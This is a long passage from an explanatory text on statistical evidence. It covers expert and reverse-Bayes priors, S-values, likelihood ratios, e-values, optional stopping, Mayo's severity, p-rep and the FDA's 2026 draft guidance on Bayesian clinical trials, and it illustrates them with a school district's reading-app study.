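This prior rests on far more data than the others, but it cannot give the probability that a treatment, such as a homeopathic pill, has no effect at all. Its curves are smooth, so they give an effect of exactly zero a probability of zero. About a third of the trials belong to the narrowest curve, where true effects are typically well under one standard error, and z values alone could hardly distinguish these effects from zero.

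The prior also suits only trials that the reader has no particular reason to think unusual. The Cochrane trials are not a random sample of all trials, and if disappointing ones are less likely to get into the database, the fitted effects will be too large. The data did not show which direction favoured the treatment, so the model treats benefit and harm alike. Van Zwet and colleagues note that readers always know more about a particular trial, such as the disease and treatment, and may prefer a prior from studies on the same topic. They expect the general pattern, but not the numbers, to hold in other fields where power is low, so the school district could not use the table for its reading app.

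### Asking experts

When there are no comparable studies, the prior has to come from people who know the subject. They usually find it hard to draw a probability curve, so an interviewer asks simpler questions. Commonly, the interviewer asks for a value that the effect is equally likely to be above or below, and then for a range that has an even chance of containing the effect. Suppose an expert on reading apps answers 0 to the first question and −0.067 to 0.067 to the second. These answers fit a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which is the prior the district has been using.

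To find the probability an expert gives to the app having any effect, the interviewer can ask the expert to choose between two imaginary bets. The expert could win a prize if the app works, or win the same prize by drawing a red ball from a bag in which 30% of the balls are red. If the expert prefers the bag, the interviewer lowers the share of red balls until the two bets seem equally good. That share is the expert's prior probability. With several experts, the interviewer can average their answers, or let them discuss the question and answer again.

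The best evidence on the accuracy of such judgements comes from forecasts of replications. Before the markets opened, Dreber and colleagues asked the traders for their own probability that each study would replicate. The average answer was on the right side of 50% for 23 of 40 studies (58%). Giving more weight to people who rated themselves as more expert reduced the share to 50%. Predicting that every replication would fail would have been right for about 62% of these studies.

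Later groups of forecasters did better. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research* reports that across four projects, surveys were right 66% of the time and markets 73%. Much of this success may come from information available without experts. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the organizers set the opening market prices from the original p values alone, and those prices classified 76% of the claims correctly, compared with 72% for the surveys and 69% for the final market prices. With so few replications, these differences could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that trading improved on the p value.

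Markets and surveys also tend to agree with each other more than with the replication results. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, the average survey answer correlated .90 with the market price and .48 with whether the study replicated. If the participants shared a mistaken view, comparing the two methods would not reveal it.

All of these forecasters had seen a published result, so the studies tested their posterior probabilities. The studies provide little evidence about how well experts can judge a hypothesis before anyone has tested it, as setting a prior requires.

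Colquhoun rejects expert priors altogether. He argues that relying on them is an appeal to authority and risks reinforcing current prejudices. He adds that there would be as many answers as experts, and calls the result "fantasy science". His rejection seems too strong if the experts have to give reasons that others can check. But his warning is fair for a single number from one expert, especially one who hopes the hypothesis is true.

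### Working backwards

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1950 that Bayes' theorem could also run in the other direction. Instead of choosing a prior and calculating a posterior probability, a researcher can choose the posterior probability and calculate the prior that would lead to it:

prior odds = posterior odds / Bayes factor.

Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, retell Good's example about extrasensory perception, in which someone correctly guesses a series of random digits from 0 to 9. Assuming the power never fails if it exists, each correct guess multiplies the odds that it exists by 10. After three correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds were below 1 to 1,000 should still think the power probably doesn't exist.

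Good also used imaginary results to find out what people's priors were. A sceptic may not know what probability to give to extrasensory perception, but may know that about six correct guesses would make it seem as likely as not. That sceptic's prior odds are about one to a million.

Robert Matthews, Leonhard Held and David Colquhoun have applied this reverse-Bayes analysis to published p values. Suppose a researcher gets p = .05 and wants the false positive risk to be no more than 5%. A risk of 5% means posterior odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, in favour of a real effect. For the well-powered experiment in the previous section, the Bayes factor is 2.76. The prior odds must therefore be at least 19/2.76, or 6.9 to 1, which means the researcher would have to be at least 87% sure (6.9/7.9) that the effect was real before doing the experiment.

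Colquhoun gives the required prior for other p values from the same kind of experiment:

| p value | Prior probability needed for a 5% false positive risk |
|---|---|
| .05 | 87% |
| .025 | 76% |
| .01 | 55% |
| .005 | 40% |
| .001 | 16% |

He applies the method to a *Science* paper reporting that magnetic stimulation of the brain improved memory, with p = .043. The required prior is 85% if we assume adequate power, which may be optimistic for a sample of eight. Few readers would have been that confident beforehand that the stimulation would help.

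Calculating the required prior avoids having to assume a prior probability, but it still requires an assumption about the alternative hypothesis, because the Bayes factor depends on it. For the reading app's p value of .05, the district would have to be 80% sure of an effect beforehand if the alternative is that the app adds exactly 0.1 standard deviations, and 91% sure if it uses its normal prior for the size of the effect. In this case, both alternatives lead to much the same conclusion.

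Held used the method to find when the common misreading of a p value would be correct, that is, when the false positive risk would equal p. With symmetric priors, this requires the null hypothesis to have a prior probability of at most 15% at p = .05 and at most 11% at p = .005. People who read p values this way are in effect assuming that nearly all the effects researchers test are real.

Matthews's version works with the size of an effect and does not need an exact null hypothesis. It starts from a significant result and asks how sceptical someone would have to be to remain unconvinced. The sceptic's prior is a normal curve centred on zero, just narrow enough that the 95% posterior interval reaches zero. If the ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from L to U, then 95% of this prior lies between −S and S, where

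S = (U − L)² / (4√(UL)).

Held and colleagues apply this to the RECOVERY trial, in which corticosteroids reduced the odds of death among hospital patients with COVID-19 by about 41% (p = .0002). The formula shows that sceptics could still doubt this result if they had good reason to believe that such drugs hardly ever reduce the odds of death by more than 16%. That belief would need a lot of support, because it carries as much information as an earlier trial in which 389 of 1,038 patients died in each group. For the reading app, L is zero and S has no upper limit, so even the mildest scepticism of this kind is enough to make the result unconvincing.

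A finding may be so new that there is no outside evidence to compare with the sceptic's prior. For these cases, Matthews suggested calling the result credible only if the estimate lies outside the range from −S to S, which requires a p value of .013 or less. Held's stricter version also allows for the uncertainty of the estimate and requires a p value of .0056 or less.

A reverse-Bayes analysis works backwards from a conclusion to the prior it requires. The researcher states that requirement openly, for example by writing "this conclusion needs a prior of 87%", and readers can reject the prior. Some statisticians object that working backwards is cheating, because it lets researchers choose whatever prior gives the answer they want. It would be cheating to present the resulting prior as a belief held all along, but a researcher who states it as a requirement gains no advantage from the calculation.

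Another objection is that the method only moves the judgement to the reader. Colquhoun agrees, and regards this as the method's purpose. He argues that inference has to involve a subjective judgement, and that it is better for researchers to state what they need to assume than to choose an arbitrary prior. They then have to argue that the assumption is plausible, and readers decide whether they are convinced. Readers with different background knowledge can reach different conclusions from the same published number.

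This helps most when the required prior is very high or very low. Hardly anyone needs a base rate to reject a required prior of 87% for an unexpected finding, or to accept one of 1% for a treatment that has already done well in several trials. A required prior of 40%, as for p = .005, is harder to judge. A psychologist who accepts the median of 9% from the prediction markets will find it too high, while a doctor reading about a drug that succeeded in earlier trials may find it modest. Both still need a prior of their own from one of the sources above.

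## What can be said about evidence without a prior probability?

Many statisticians would rather not turn a p value into the probability of a hypothesis, because that probability depends on a prior, which two analysts may choose differently. An experimenter can help make the model of the data true, for example by assigning treatments at random, but has no comparable way to produce the right prior. Stephen Senn, whom Mayo quotes in *Why significance testers should reject the argument to “redefine statistical significance”*, wants p values left alone, not deformed into "second class Bayesian posterior probabilities".

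People who share this view have proposed several other measures of evidence. None requires a prior probability for the null hypothesis or gives a posterior probability.

### Surprise, measured in coin tosses

The simplest proposal keeps the p value and changes its scale. Rafi and Greenland (2019), in *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science*, ask how many heads in a row from a fair coin would be as improbable as the result. A run of s heads has a probability of 1/2^s, so the answer, which they call the S-value, is

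s = −log₂ p.

The S value, −log2(p), is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of getting heads on a single toss of a fair coin. A p value of .05 gives 4.3 bits, slightly more than the surprise of four heads in a row. Rafi and Greenland point out that if half of such patients recover anyway, hardly anyone would recommend a new treatment because four out of four patients recovered.

S-values make differences between p values easier to judge. The p values .9999 and .90 are about 0.1 apart, as are .10 and .0001, but the first pair differs by 0.15 bits and the second by 10 bits, or ten more heads in a row. Every p value between .025 and .10 is within one coin toss of .05, which makes a sharp cut-off at .05 hard to defend. Physicists' standard for announcing a new particle is equivalent to about 22 heads in a row. An S-value is also hard to mistake for the probability of a hypothesis, because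 it is above 1 whenever p is below .5.

Rafi and Greenland apply the S-value to a study of antidepressants in pregnancy. Children whose mothers had taken the drugs had a 61% higher rate of autism diagnoses, with p = .0505. Because the result was not significant, the researchers reported that there was no association. The data contain 4.3 bits of information against no association but only 1.4 bits against a doubled rate, so the hypothesis the researchers chose fits the data worse than a doubling does.

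However, an S-value is only a p value on a different scale. It does not account for sample size or what the alternative hypothesis predicts, so data with an S-value of 4.3 bits can favour the null hypothesis, as in the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. It measures only information against a hypothesis, and a flaw in the study's other assumptions can also produce a high S-value. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) adds that the bits do not measure how rare the hypothesis is, since the calculation assumes the hypothesis is true.

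Adding up S-values from independent studies also takes care. Even when the null hypothesis is true, each study yields an average of 1.4 bits, so ten studies of a useless drug will total about 14 bits, which would be impressive from a single study. Rafi and Greenland admit that there is little evidence that any proposed reform, including theirs, improves how researchers report results.

### Likelihood ratios

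A likelihood ratio compares how probable the data are under two specific hypotheses. If neither hypothesis has unknown parameters, the ratio equals the Bayes factor and needs no prior of any kind. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes a school of statisticians, the likelihoodists, who regard this ratio as the proper measure of evidence. They hold that data can support one hypothesis over another but cannot count for or against a hypothesis on its own.

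For the reading app, where the estimate was 0.07 standard deviations, the school district can calculate both measures for any effect it cares about.

| Supposed true effect | Two-sided p value | Bits of information against it | Likelihood ratio over no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | .0008 | 10.3 | 1/41 |
| 0 | .05 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 0.05 | .58 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | .40 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
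| 0.14 | .05 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | .0003 | 11.8 | 1/110 |

A result can have a low p value without having a high likelihood ratio. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) gives an example in which a measurement has a standard deviation of 10. Its average is 0 under the null hypothesis and 1 under the alternative, and the measurement turns out to be 30. The one-sided p value is about .001, which is less likely than nine heads in a row from a fair coin. But the likelihood ratio for the alternative is only 1.34, because the measurement is too noisy to distinguish 0 from 1.

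A researcher with no particular alternative in mind may use the one that fits the result best, which gives the largest possible likelihood ratio, exp(z²/2). For the reading app, this is the 6.8 found earlier. *Resurrecting the One-sided P-value as a Likelihood Ratio* (Adams, 2021) proposes a different formula, which gives 10.25 for the same result. That formula uses the probabilities of ranges of results, not the probability of the observed result. The 10.25 can't be a likelihood ratio in the usual sense, because no effect size makes the district's estimate more than 6.8 times as probable as an effect of zero does.

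Even 6.8 overstates the evidence for the alternative, because the district would have picked that alternative after seeing the result. The best-fitting effect always fits the data at least as well as zero effect, so this ratio is never below 1. If the app did nothing, half of all studies would still give a ratio of at least 1.26. The problem gets worse when the alternative can be any hypothesis at all. The statistician George Barnard remarked that there is always a rival hypothesis on which things had to turn out exactly as they did. If a coin lands heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, the hypothesis that it had to land that way is favoured over a fair coin by 32 to 1, and any other sequence of five tosses would have had a matching hypothesis favoured by just as much.

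### Bets against the null hypothesis

Stating the alternative in advance solves this problem. The test can then be thought of as a bet. Someone who doubts the null hypothesis pays $1 for a ticket whose payoff depends on the data. The payoff is never negative, and if the null hypothesis is true, it averages at most $1. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, call this payoff an e-value. A large e-value means that either the doubter got lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

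In the tea-tasting example, the alternative to guessing was a 3/4 chance of being right on each cup. A doubter can start with $1 and stake everything on each cup, with the money multiplied by 1.5 after a right answer and by 0.5 after a wrong one. If the taster is guessing, the two outcomes are equally probable and the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair. Five right answers turn $1 into $7.59. This matches the earlier Bayes factor of 7.6 because the multipliers are the likelihood ratios, 3/4 divided by 1/2 and 1/4 divided by 1/2.

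If the null hypothesis is true, an e-value of 20 or more has a probability of at most 1/20. This is because e-values are never negative and, under the null hypothesis, their average is at most 1. If the probability were 1/10, for example, e-values of 20 or more would alone add at least 20 × 1/10 = 2 to the average. The same argument works for any positive number in place of 20.

An ordinary test at the .05 level is a crude bet of this kind, paying $20 if p is .05 or less and nothing otherwise. A researcher who gets p = .001 can't claim to have won $1,000, though. That would have required choosing the .001 level beforehand, and Shafer calls pretending to have done so cheating. To turn a p value into an e-value, the researcher has to shrink 1/p with a formula called a calibrator. Vovk and Wang give a simple family, which has the same form as the curves behind the Bayes factor bound 1/(−e p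 ln p):

e = κp^(κ−1), for any κ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance.

With κ = 1/2, the e-value is 1/(2√p). It is 2.2 for p = .05 and 5 for p = .01, and it reaches 20 only when p falls to about .0006.

Other calibrators give different answers. Shafer's favourite, 1/√p − 1, gives 3.5 for p = .05. In *There are natural scores* (2021), a comment on Shafer's work, Greenland proposes the S-value, calculated with natural logarithms, which gives 3.0. Nobody has a decisive argument for one calibrator over another, but the researcher must not pick whichever gives the largest number for the observed p value. The Bayes factor bound is not itself an e-value because, as Vovk and Wang warn, it makes this kind of choice, using the best κ for each p value.

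Chugg and colleagues recommend designing a bet for the study instead of calibrating a p value, because calibrated e-values tend to grow slowly when there is a real effect. Even a well-designed bet has less power than a test at p < .05. If the district had bet on an effect of exactly 0.1, it would have needed z = 2.47 to multiply its money by 20. If the effect really is 0.1, the chance of reaching that z is 63%, compared with an 80% chance of getting p < .05.

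E-values are easy to combine. A researcher can multiply the e-values from successive independent studies, which is like reinvesting the winnings from one bet in the next. If several analyses use the same data, the average of their e-values is still an e-value. Shafer imagines a scientist who tests 20 chemicals, staking $1 on each at the .05 level. The first 19 bets lose and the last one pays $20. Someone who hears only about the last test will be impressed, but the scientist staked $20 in total and only broke even.

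Winning a bet against the null hypothesis does not always support a particular alternative. Chugg and colleagues describe a test of random number generators that tries to compress their output with the zip file format. If the digits were random, the probability of saving 10 bits or more would be at most 1 in 1,024. A saving of that size is good evidence that the digits are not random, but it is not evidence that zip describes how the generator works. A low e-value is even harder to interpret, because the bet may have been poorly chosen.

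### Stopping when the result looks good

In Chugg and colleagues' main example, a trial of 50 patients gives p = .10, and the head of the laboratory pays for 30 more. Deciding whether to collect more data after seeing the results is called optional stopping, and it invalidates an ordinary p value. The researchers would have stopped at 50 patients if the first result had been significant, so they had two chances of a false positive. If researchers keep adding patients and retesting without limit, they are certain to get a p value below .05 eventually.

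In a second version of the story, the head hears only that the first result is "promising" and orders the extra patients, then learns that p was .10 and cancels them, so the trial ends with the 50 patients originally planned. Its p value is still invalid, because the trial would have continued if the data had been different. Critics find it absurd that evidence should depend on what someone would have done in circumstances that never arose. Defenders of p values reply that a false positive rate is a property of the whole procedure, including what the researchers would have done with other results.

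The tea-tasting bet avoids this problem. The student can keep tasting indefinitely, and the doubter's money rises or falls after each cup. No rule for when to quit makes a fair game profitable on average, so if the student is only guessing, a doubter who plans to stop at $20 still ends with at most $1 on average. The doubter therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, even if the tasting has no set end. This holds for e-values built up by multiplication, as here, but an e-value designed for a complete study of fixed size may have no meaning halfway through.

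Bayesians usually regard the reason for stopping data collection as irrelevant, because it doesn't change how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Mayo (2026) objects in *Severe Testing* that a researcher who ignores the stopping rule can always find strong evidence against a true null hypothesis, using either Bayes factors or p values.

Mayo's objection holds for Bayes factors that use the best-fitting alternative, because their ratio depends only on z, and z will eventually pass any fixed value. But if the null hypothesis is exact and the analyst chooses a proper prior for the effect in advance, the Bayes factor is an e-value and has the same protection. With a unit-information prior, for example, a Bayes factor of 20 requires z = 3.3 after 100 observations and z = 3.9 after 10,000. Mayo accepts this protection only for two specific hypotheses stated in advance, but Chugg and colleagues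 show that the alternative can also be a distribution of effects.

The protection disappears when the null hypothesis is "zero or less" and both hypotheses have smooth priors. If the true effect is exactly zero, a researcher who keeps collecting data will eventually find strong evidence for a benefit. A Bayesian can answer that anyone who takes an effect of exactly zero seriously should have given it a prior probability above zero.

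| Apparent evidence against a true null hypothesis | Probability of reaching it with unlimited looks |
|---|---|
| p value below .05 | 100% |
| Likelihood ratio of 20 for the best-fitting effect | 100% |
| Likelihood ratio of 20 for an effect stated in advance | at most 5% |
| Bayes factor of 20 against an exact null hypothesis, with a proper prior chosen in advance | at most 5% |
| Bayes factor of 20 against "zero or less", with smooth priors, when the effect is exactly zero | 100% |
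| E-values multiplied together to reach 20 | at most 5% |

Chugg and colleagues compared these measures on 21 properties that different schools of statistics want from a measure of evidence. P values did worst on the properties that involve adding data or studies along the way. Likelihood ratios and Bayes factors did well on most of these but always need a second hypothesis. The comparison favours e-values overall, though Ramdas and Grünwald have developed much of the theory behind them, and Chugg and colleagues warn against treating the list as a scorecard. They also concede that two analysts can place different bets on the same data and get different e-values, so avoiding a prior probability for the hypothesis does not remove the analyst's judgement.

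### How severely has a claim been tested?

Mayo argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. Mayo rejects the idea that evidence is a ratio between hypotheses, and wants researchers to report how well they have tested a claim, not how probable it is.

In Mayo's main example, inspectors take 100 readings of water temperature to test whether the average is above 150 degrees. The readings average 152, with a standard error of 1. If the true average were only 151, a result of 152 or lower would occur 84% of the time, so the claim "above 151" has passed with a severity of .84. For "above 153" the severity is only .16, because water at 153 degrees would usually give a higher average. A significance test alone would have shown only that the true average is probably above 150, not by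 how much.

In this simple case, the severity of a claim is 1 minus the one-sided p value for its opposite, so it equals the claim's posterior probability under a flat prior. For the reading app, the claim that the effect is above 0.05 has a severity of .71, the same as its probability under the flat prior. Mayo does not interpret severity as the probability that a claim is true, and the two numbers differ when researchers search for a result.

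Suppose a drug trial finds no overall benefit, and the researchers go through subgroups until they find one in which treated patients did better. The likelihood ratio for a benefit in that subgroup is the same as if they had predicted it. The severity of the test is low, because the search would probably have turned up some such subgroup even if the drug were useless. A Bayesian can give the subgroup claim a low prior probability, but Mayo thinks this mistakes the problem, because the search would be a poor test of the claim even if we already had good reason to believe it.

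Mayo also objects to comparing two hypotheses when both may be wrong. Seeing one white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" by an infinite factor, even though it barely tests the figure of 90%. The objection counts against many uses of Bayes factors, but a Bayesian can avoid it by spreading a prior over every possible percentage, and Mayo does not extend it to all Bayesian inference.

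*Error and Inference* (2011), a critical review of a book that Mayo edited with Aris Spanos, asks why a Bayes factor could not provide a severe test as well as a p value does. The reviewer cites theorems showing that Bayes factors converge on the true hypothesis as data accumulate. Mayo answers that the probability of error has to be low in the study at hand, and that being right in the long run is not enough.

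Bayesians also reply, more practically, that people have to act on what they learn. Suppose the app costs the district $1 per pupil and is worth $3 per pupil if it helps. Buying it makes sense if the probability that it helps is above 1/3. The severity of the claim that it helps is .975, but the district can't use that in place of the probability. A homeopathic pill that reached z = 1.96 in a trial of the same design would have the same p value, S-value and severity, and few people would think the pill equally worth buying.

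Mayo separates the choice of action from the evidence. Neyman and Pearson's theory does guide action, by setting error rates according to how much harm each kind of mistake would do. But the expected harm from false positives also depends on how often the null hypothesis is true, so calculating it requires a prior probability. A district that has to decide can multiply a likelihood ratio by its own prior odds to get the posterior odds, and from those the probability it needs. There is no such rule for an S-value or a severity.

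## How can a tentative probability be reported in place of a p value, or beside it?

A paper can report the probability of a hypothesis if it states the assumptions behind that probability alongside it. It should also report the p value, because a reader who rejects those assumptions can use the p value and the sample size to calculate a probability under different ones.

### What the report has to contain

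Suppose a second school district tries the reading app on 100 pairs of pupils. The app users score 0.28 standard deviations higher than their partners on average. The standard error is 0.1, so z is 2.81 and the two-sided p value is .005. To check the district's probability, or replace it with their own, readers would need the following:

| Item | The district's entry |
|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The app's average effect is zero, or within about 0.025 of zero |
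| Alternative hypothesis | The app has a larger effect than that, good or bad |
| Prior probability of an effect | 50%, with results for 10% and 80% as well |
| Prior for the size of an effect | Normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 (a unit-information prior) |
| Result | 0.28 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.48), p = .005, 100 pairs |
| Bayes factor | 4.9 in favour of an effect |
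| Posterior probability of an effect | 83% |
| Number of analyses | One, planned in advance |

If the district had left out the Bayes factor, a reader could estimate it with the 3p√n shortcut, which gives about 6.7 for these data. With that value, a prior probability of 10% becomes 43%, 50% becomes 87% and 80% becomes 96%.

The exact figure of 4.9 is still the one to print. The district should also show what happens under other priors for the size of an effect:

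| Prior for the size of an effect | Bayes factor | From a prior probability of 10% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.1 | 5.1 | 36% | 84% | 95% |
| Standard deviation 0.3 | 11 | 55% | 92% | 98% |
| Standard deviation 1 | 4.9 | 35% | 83% | 95% |
| Standard deviation 1, by the 3p√n shortcut | 6.7 | 43% | 87% | 96% |

The prior probability matters much more here than the prior for the size of an effect. But the prior for size strongly affects how big the effect is likely to be, which a district would want to know when deciding whether to buy the app. If that prior has a standard deviation of 1, the effect (if there is one) is probably between 0.08 and 0.47. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is probably between 0 and 0.28, and the best estimate falls from 0.28 to 0.14.

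Most papers would report the result in a sentence like this one:

> Pupils who used the app scored significantly higher than their partners (p = .005).

The district could print this instead:

> Pupils who used the app scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than their partners (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.48, p = .005). If the probability of an effect was 50% before the study, it is now about 83%. If it was 10%, it is now about 35%. Both results assume that real effects follow a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.

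The usual sentence encourages every reader to conclude that the app works. Readers who think most apps fail can conclude from the longer sentence that this app probably has no effect either, despite the small p value.

Mac Giolla and Ly (2019), in *What to do with all these Bayes factors*, make the same comparison for a published study of lie detection. One of its Bayes factors was 3.58 in favour of an effect. With a prior probability of 50%, the probability of an effect becomes 78%. They also tried a prior of 8%, because a reanalysis of older research had suggested that hardly any known signs of lying were real. That gives 24%. With the 8% prior, the Bayes factor would have to exceed 11.5 for an effect to be more likely than not.

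They offer the 8% only as an illustration, and it is probably too high. It represents the share of published findings that are real, and those findings already have a significant result, so the prior for an untested sign of lying should be lower.

### Proposals that require less

Many researchers are unwilling to state a prior, so some statisticians have proposed reports that need fewer assumptions. In *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016) recommend that researchers report a study's power divided by α when they describe its design. This ratio is 16 to 1 for the usual 80% power at the .05 level. When researchers report the result, Bayarri and colleagues recommend that they replace the ratio with the Bayes factor for the observed data.

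The ratio of power to significance level, calculated before a trial, can differ a lot from the Bayes factor for the actual result. In a trial of an HIV vaccine in Thailand, 74 of 8,198 people who received a placebo became infected, compared with 51 of 8,197 who received the vaccine. The one-sided p value was .02. The trial had 45% power at the .05 level, so the ratio was 9 to 1. Bayarri and colleagues calculate a Bayes factor of 4.0 for the actual result, using a prior based on the researchers' planning. No prior could raise it above 8.35. A result that only just reached significance would have had a Bayes factor of 2, and a result with a z of 3 would have had a Bayes factor of 35.

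They also prove that if the null hypothesis is true, the Bayes factors of significant results average exactly power divided by α. They argue that frequentists should therefore find Bayes factors as acceptable as power calculations. On this view, the prior for the size of an effect only determines which effects the test detects best, and researchers need not believe it.

Bayarri and colleagues suggest that researchers who do not want to choose even that prior report the Bayes factor bound, 1/(−e p ln p), beside the p value. For the second district, the bound is 13.9. They admit that the bound is biased towards finding an effect, and that the bias can be severe when power is low. In an extreme example with 6% power, p = .001 has a bound of 53 but an actual Bayes factor of 1.6. The bound also fails if researchers kept adding data until p was small enough, because the p value is then wrong.

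Bayarri and colleagues prefer that researchers report the posterior odds and state the prior odds separately. They suggest registering the prior odds and expected effect size before the study, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

In *Three Recommendations for Improving the Use of p-Values*, Berger and Benjamin (2019) repeat the proposal for a .005 threshold for new discoveries, and would call results with p values between .005 and .05 "suggestive". They also recommend that researchers report the Bayes factor bound with the p value and, if they can, multiply the bound by their prior odds.

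Colquhoun proposes printing a minimum false positive risk beside the p value, calculated from a prior probability of 50%. For the second district, this risk would be about 4%, assuming that a real effect would be about 0.28, the size that 100 pairs give 80% power to detect.

| What the second district could print | Value | Probability of no effect, from a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum false positive risk, assuming a real effect of 0.28 | 4% | 4% |
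| Bayes factor bound | at most 13.9 | at least 7% |
| Bayes factor with a unit-information prior | 4.9 | 17% |

All three rows use the same data and the same prior probability. Their results differ because each row allows the alternative hypothesis to predict different effects, so a paper has to state those effects whichever number it reports. The word "minimum" can also mislead, since most readers will remember the 4% and forget that the risk may be much higher.

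The most informative option is to publish the whole posterior distribution for the size of the effect. Mac Giolla and Ly give the example of a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in a study of 1,000 people. The Bayes factor is about 1.5 in favour of no effect, so it hardly helps researchers decide whether an effect exists. But the posterior distribution shows that any effect is probably very small, which is useful to anyone planning another study.

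### What happened to p-rep

The journal *Psychological Science* has tried replacing the p value with a probability. In 2005 the psychologist Peter Killeen proposed p-rep, which was supposed to be the probability of replicating an effect. The Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, recommended it to authors for a few years.

The idea behind the calculation is simple. Suppose an estimate is z standard errors above zero. Under a flat prior, the true effect follows a normal curve centred on the estimate. A second study of the same size would add its own random error, so its estimate would follow a curve with the same centre but √2 times as wide. The probability that the second estimate is also above zero is

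p-rep = Φ(z/√2).

For a two-sided p value of .05, p-rep is 92%. For .005, it is 98%.

These figures sound much more reassuring than they should, because "replicating" here means only that the second estimate has the same sign. Under the same flat prior, a study with p = .05 has a 50% chance of being followed by a significant result in the same direction. The estimate of that chance from van Zwet and colleagues' data on medical trials is about 29%.

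The flat prior is a more serious problem. A homeopathic pill that reached p = .05 would also have a p-rep of 92%. But if the pill is identical to the placebo, a second trial has a 50% chance of favouring it again. Killeen defended the flat prior by arguing that researchers should judge new results in their own right, without the "burden of history". That is reasonable for a measure of evidence, but a prediction about the next study has to take account of earlier ones.

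Critics also pointed out that p-rep is only the p value on another scale, so it adds no information. Killeen accepted this but thought p-rep matched the way researchers naturally think about their results. The original derivation also contained mathematical errors. For example, it assumed that the results of two studies were independent, then made one depend on the other. The association dropped its recommendation after these criticisms.

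Authors who printed p-rep were using a flat prior, but most readers had no way of knowing this, and the reports did not show how the probability would change under a different prior. This was the main problem, and a correct derivation of p-rep would not have solved it.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States, has gone further than any journal. In January 2026 it published a draft of FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft allows a company to define the success of a trial by a posterior probability:

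Pr(d > a) > c.

Here d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability that the company must reach. If a is zero, the left-hand side is simply the probability that the drug has some benefit, as an FDA statistician explains in FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*. The company has to choose a and c before the trial, and the FDA describes three ways of doing so:

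- A company can calibrate the criterion to the false positive rate. It sets a to zero and chooses c so that a useless drug would succeed in no more than 2.5% of trials. The FDA suggests this mainly for adaptive trials, which change as results come in, and for priors that carry no outside information.
- A company can interpret the posterior probability directly, if its prior accurately summarizes what people knew before the trial. A posterior probability of 98% then means a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective, and the question is whether 2% is small enough for the disease concerned.
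- A company can base the criterion on benefits and risks. It can raise a until the benefit would outweigh the side effects, or choose the criterion that minimizes the expected harm from wrong decisions.

For a single analysis with a flat prior, calibration gives c = .975, which is the same criterion as a one-sided p value below .025. Weighing the harms can lead to a very different threshold. If rejecting a useful drug would do four times as much harm as approving a useless one, approval does less expected harm whenever the drug has more than a 20% probability of working.

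The FDA asks companies that use a prior to look systematically for all relevant evidence, including evidence that casts doubt on the drug, and to explain why they left out any source. It also asks them to express the prior's influence as a number of patients, known as its effective sample size. They should plan analyses with other reasonable priors and report whether the new data conflict with the old.

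These requirements matter most when a company borrows data from earlier trials, for example by using results in adults to support a drug for children. Suppose the adult estimate was 3 standard errors above zero and the company uses it at full strength as the prior for children. The probability of a benefit in children would be 99.9% before any child had taken part. If an equally precise trial in children then found no difference at all, the probability would still be 98.3%, which is above the usual threshold of 97.5%. The FDA warns about this and recommends discounting the adult data, usually by widening the prior.

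The same example shows why borrowing conflicts with the usual limit on false positives. If the drug did nothing in children, the trial would still succeed 59% of the time instead of 2.5%. For priors that borrow data, the FDA recommends against judging the amount of borrowing by this rate, because the rate is calculated by assuming no effect, while the prior makes an effect probable. That reasoning is consistent, but the 59% still shows how little the trial in children could do to correct a mistaken assumption that children respond like adults.

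If the FDA agrees that a trial does not need to be calibrated to the false positive rate, it asks for other measures of reliability. One is the probability of a correct decision, which is the share of successful trials in which the drug works. It equals 1 minus the false positive risk. Companies can estimate it by simulating many trials, drawing the true effects from one prior and analysing the data with another. If the share stays high when the two priors differ, the conclusion does not depend too heavily on choosing the right prior for the analysis.

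In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek call the end of the general requirement to control false positives a major break from the past. They broadly welcome the draft but worry that companies will choose favourable priors. They propose that researchers in all Bayesian trials should state the prior clearly and show how much it affected the result.

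Others object to calibration. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports the statistician Frank Harrell's view that combining posterior probabilities with limits on false positives causes confusion, because people deciding about a drug need to know how likely it is to work. A blog post, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), expresses similar reservations. In a public comment, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2026) asked the FDA to explain when it expects calibration and when companies may interpret a posterior probability directly.

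*Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that drug companies' trade groups supported the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods but feared that its documentation requirements would discourage Bayesian trials. They also wanted the FDA to state that the methods are suitable for more than children's medicine and rare diseases. The American Academy of Pediatrics asked the agency not to treat children as a single group, since adult data may be relevant to a teenager but much less so to a small child.

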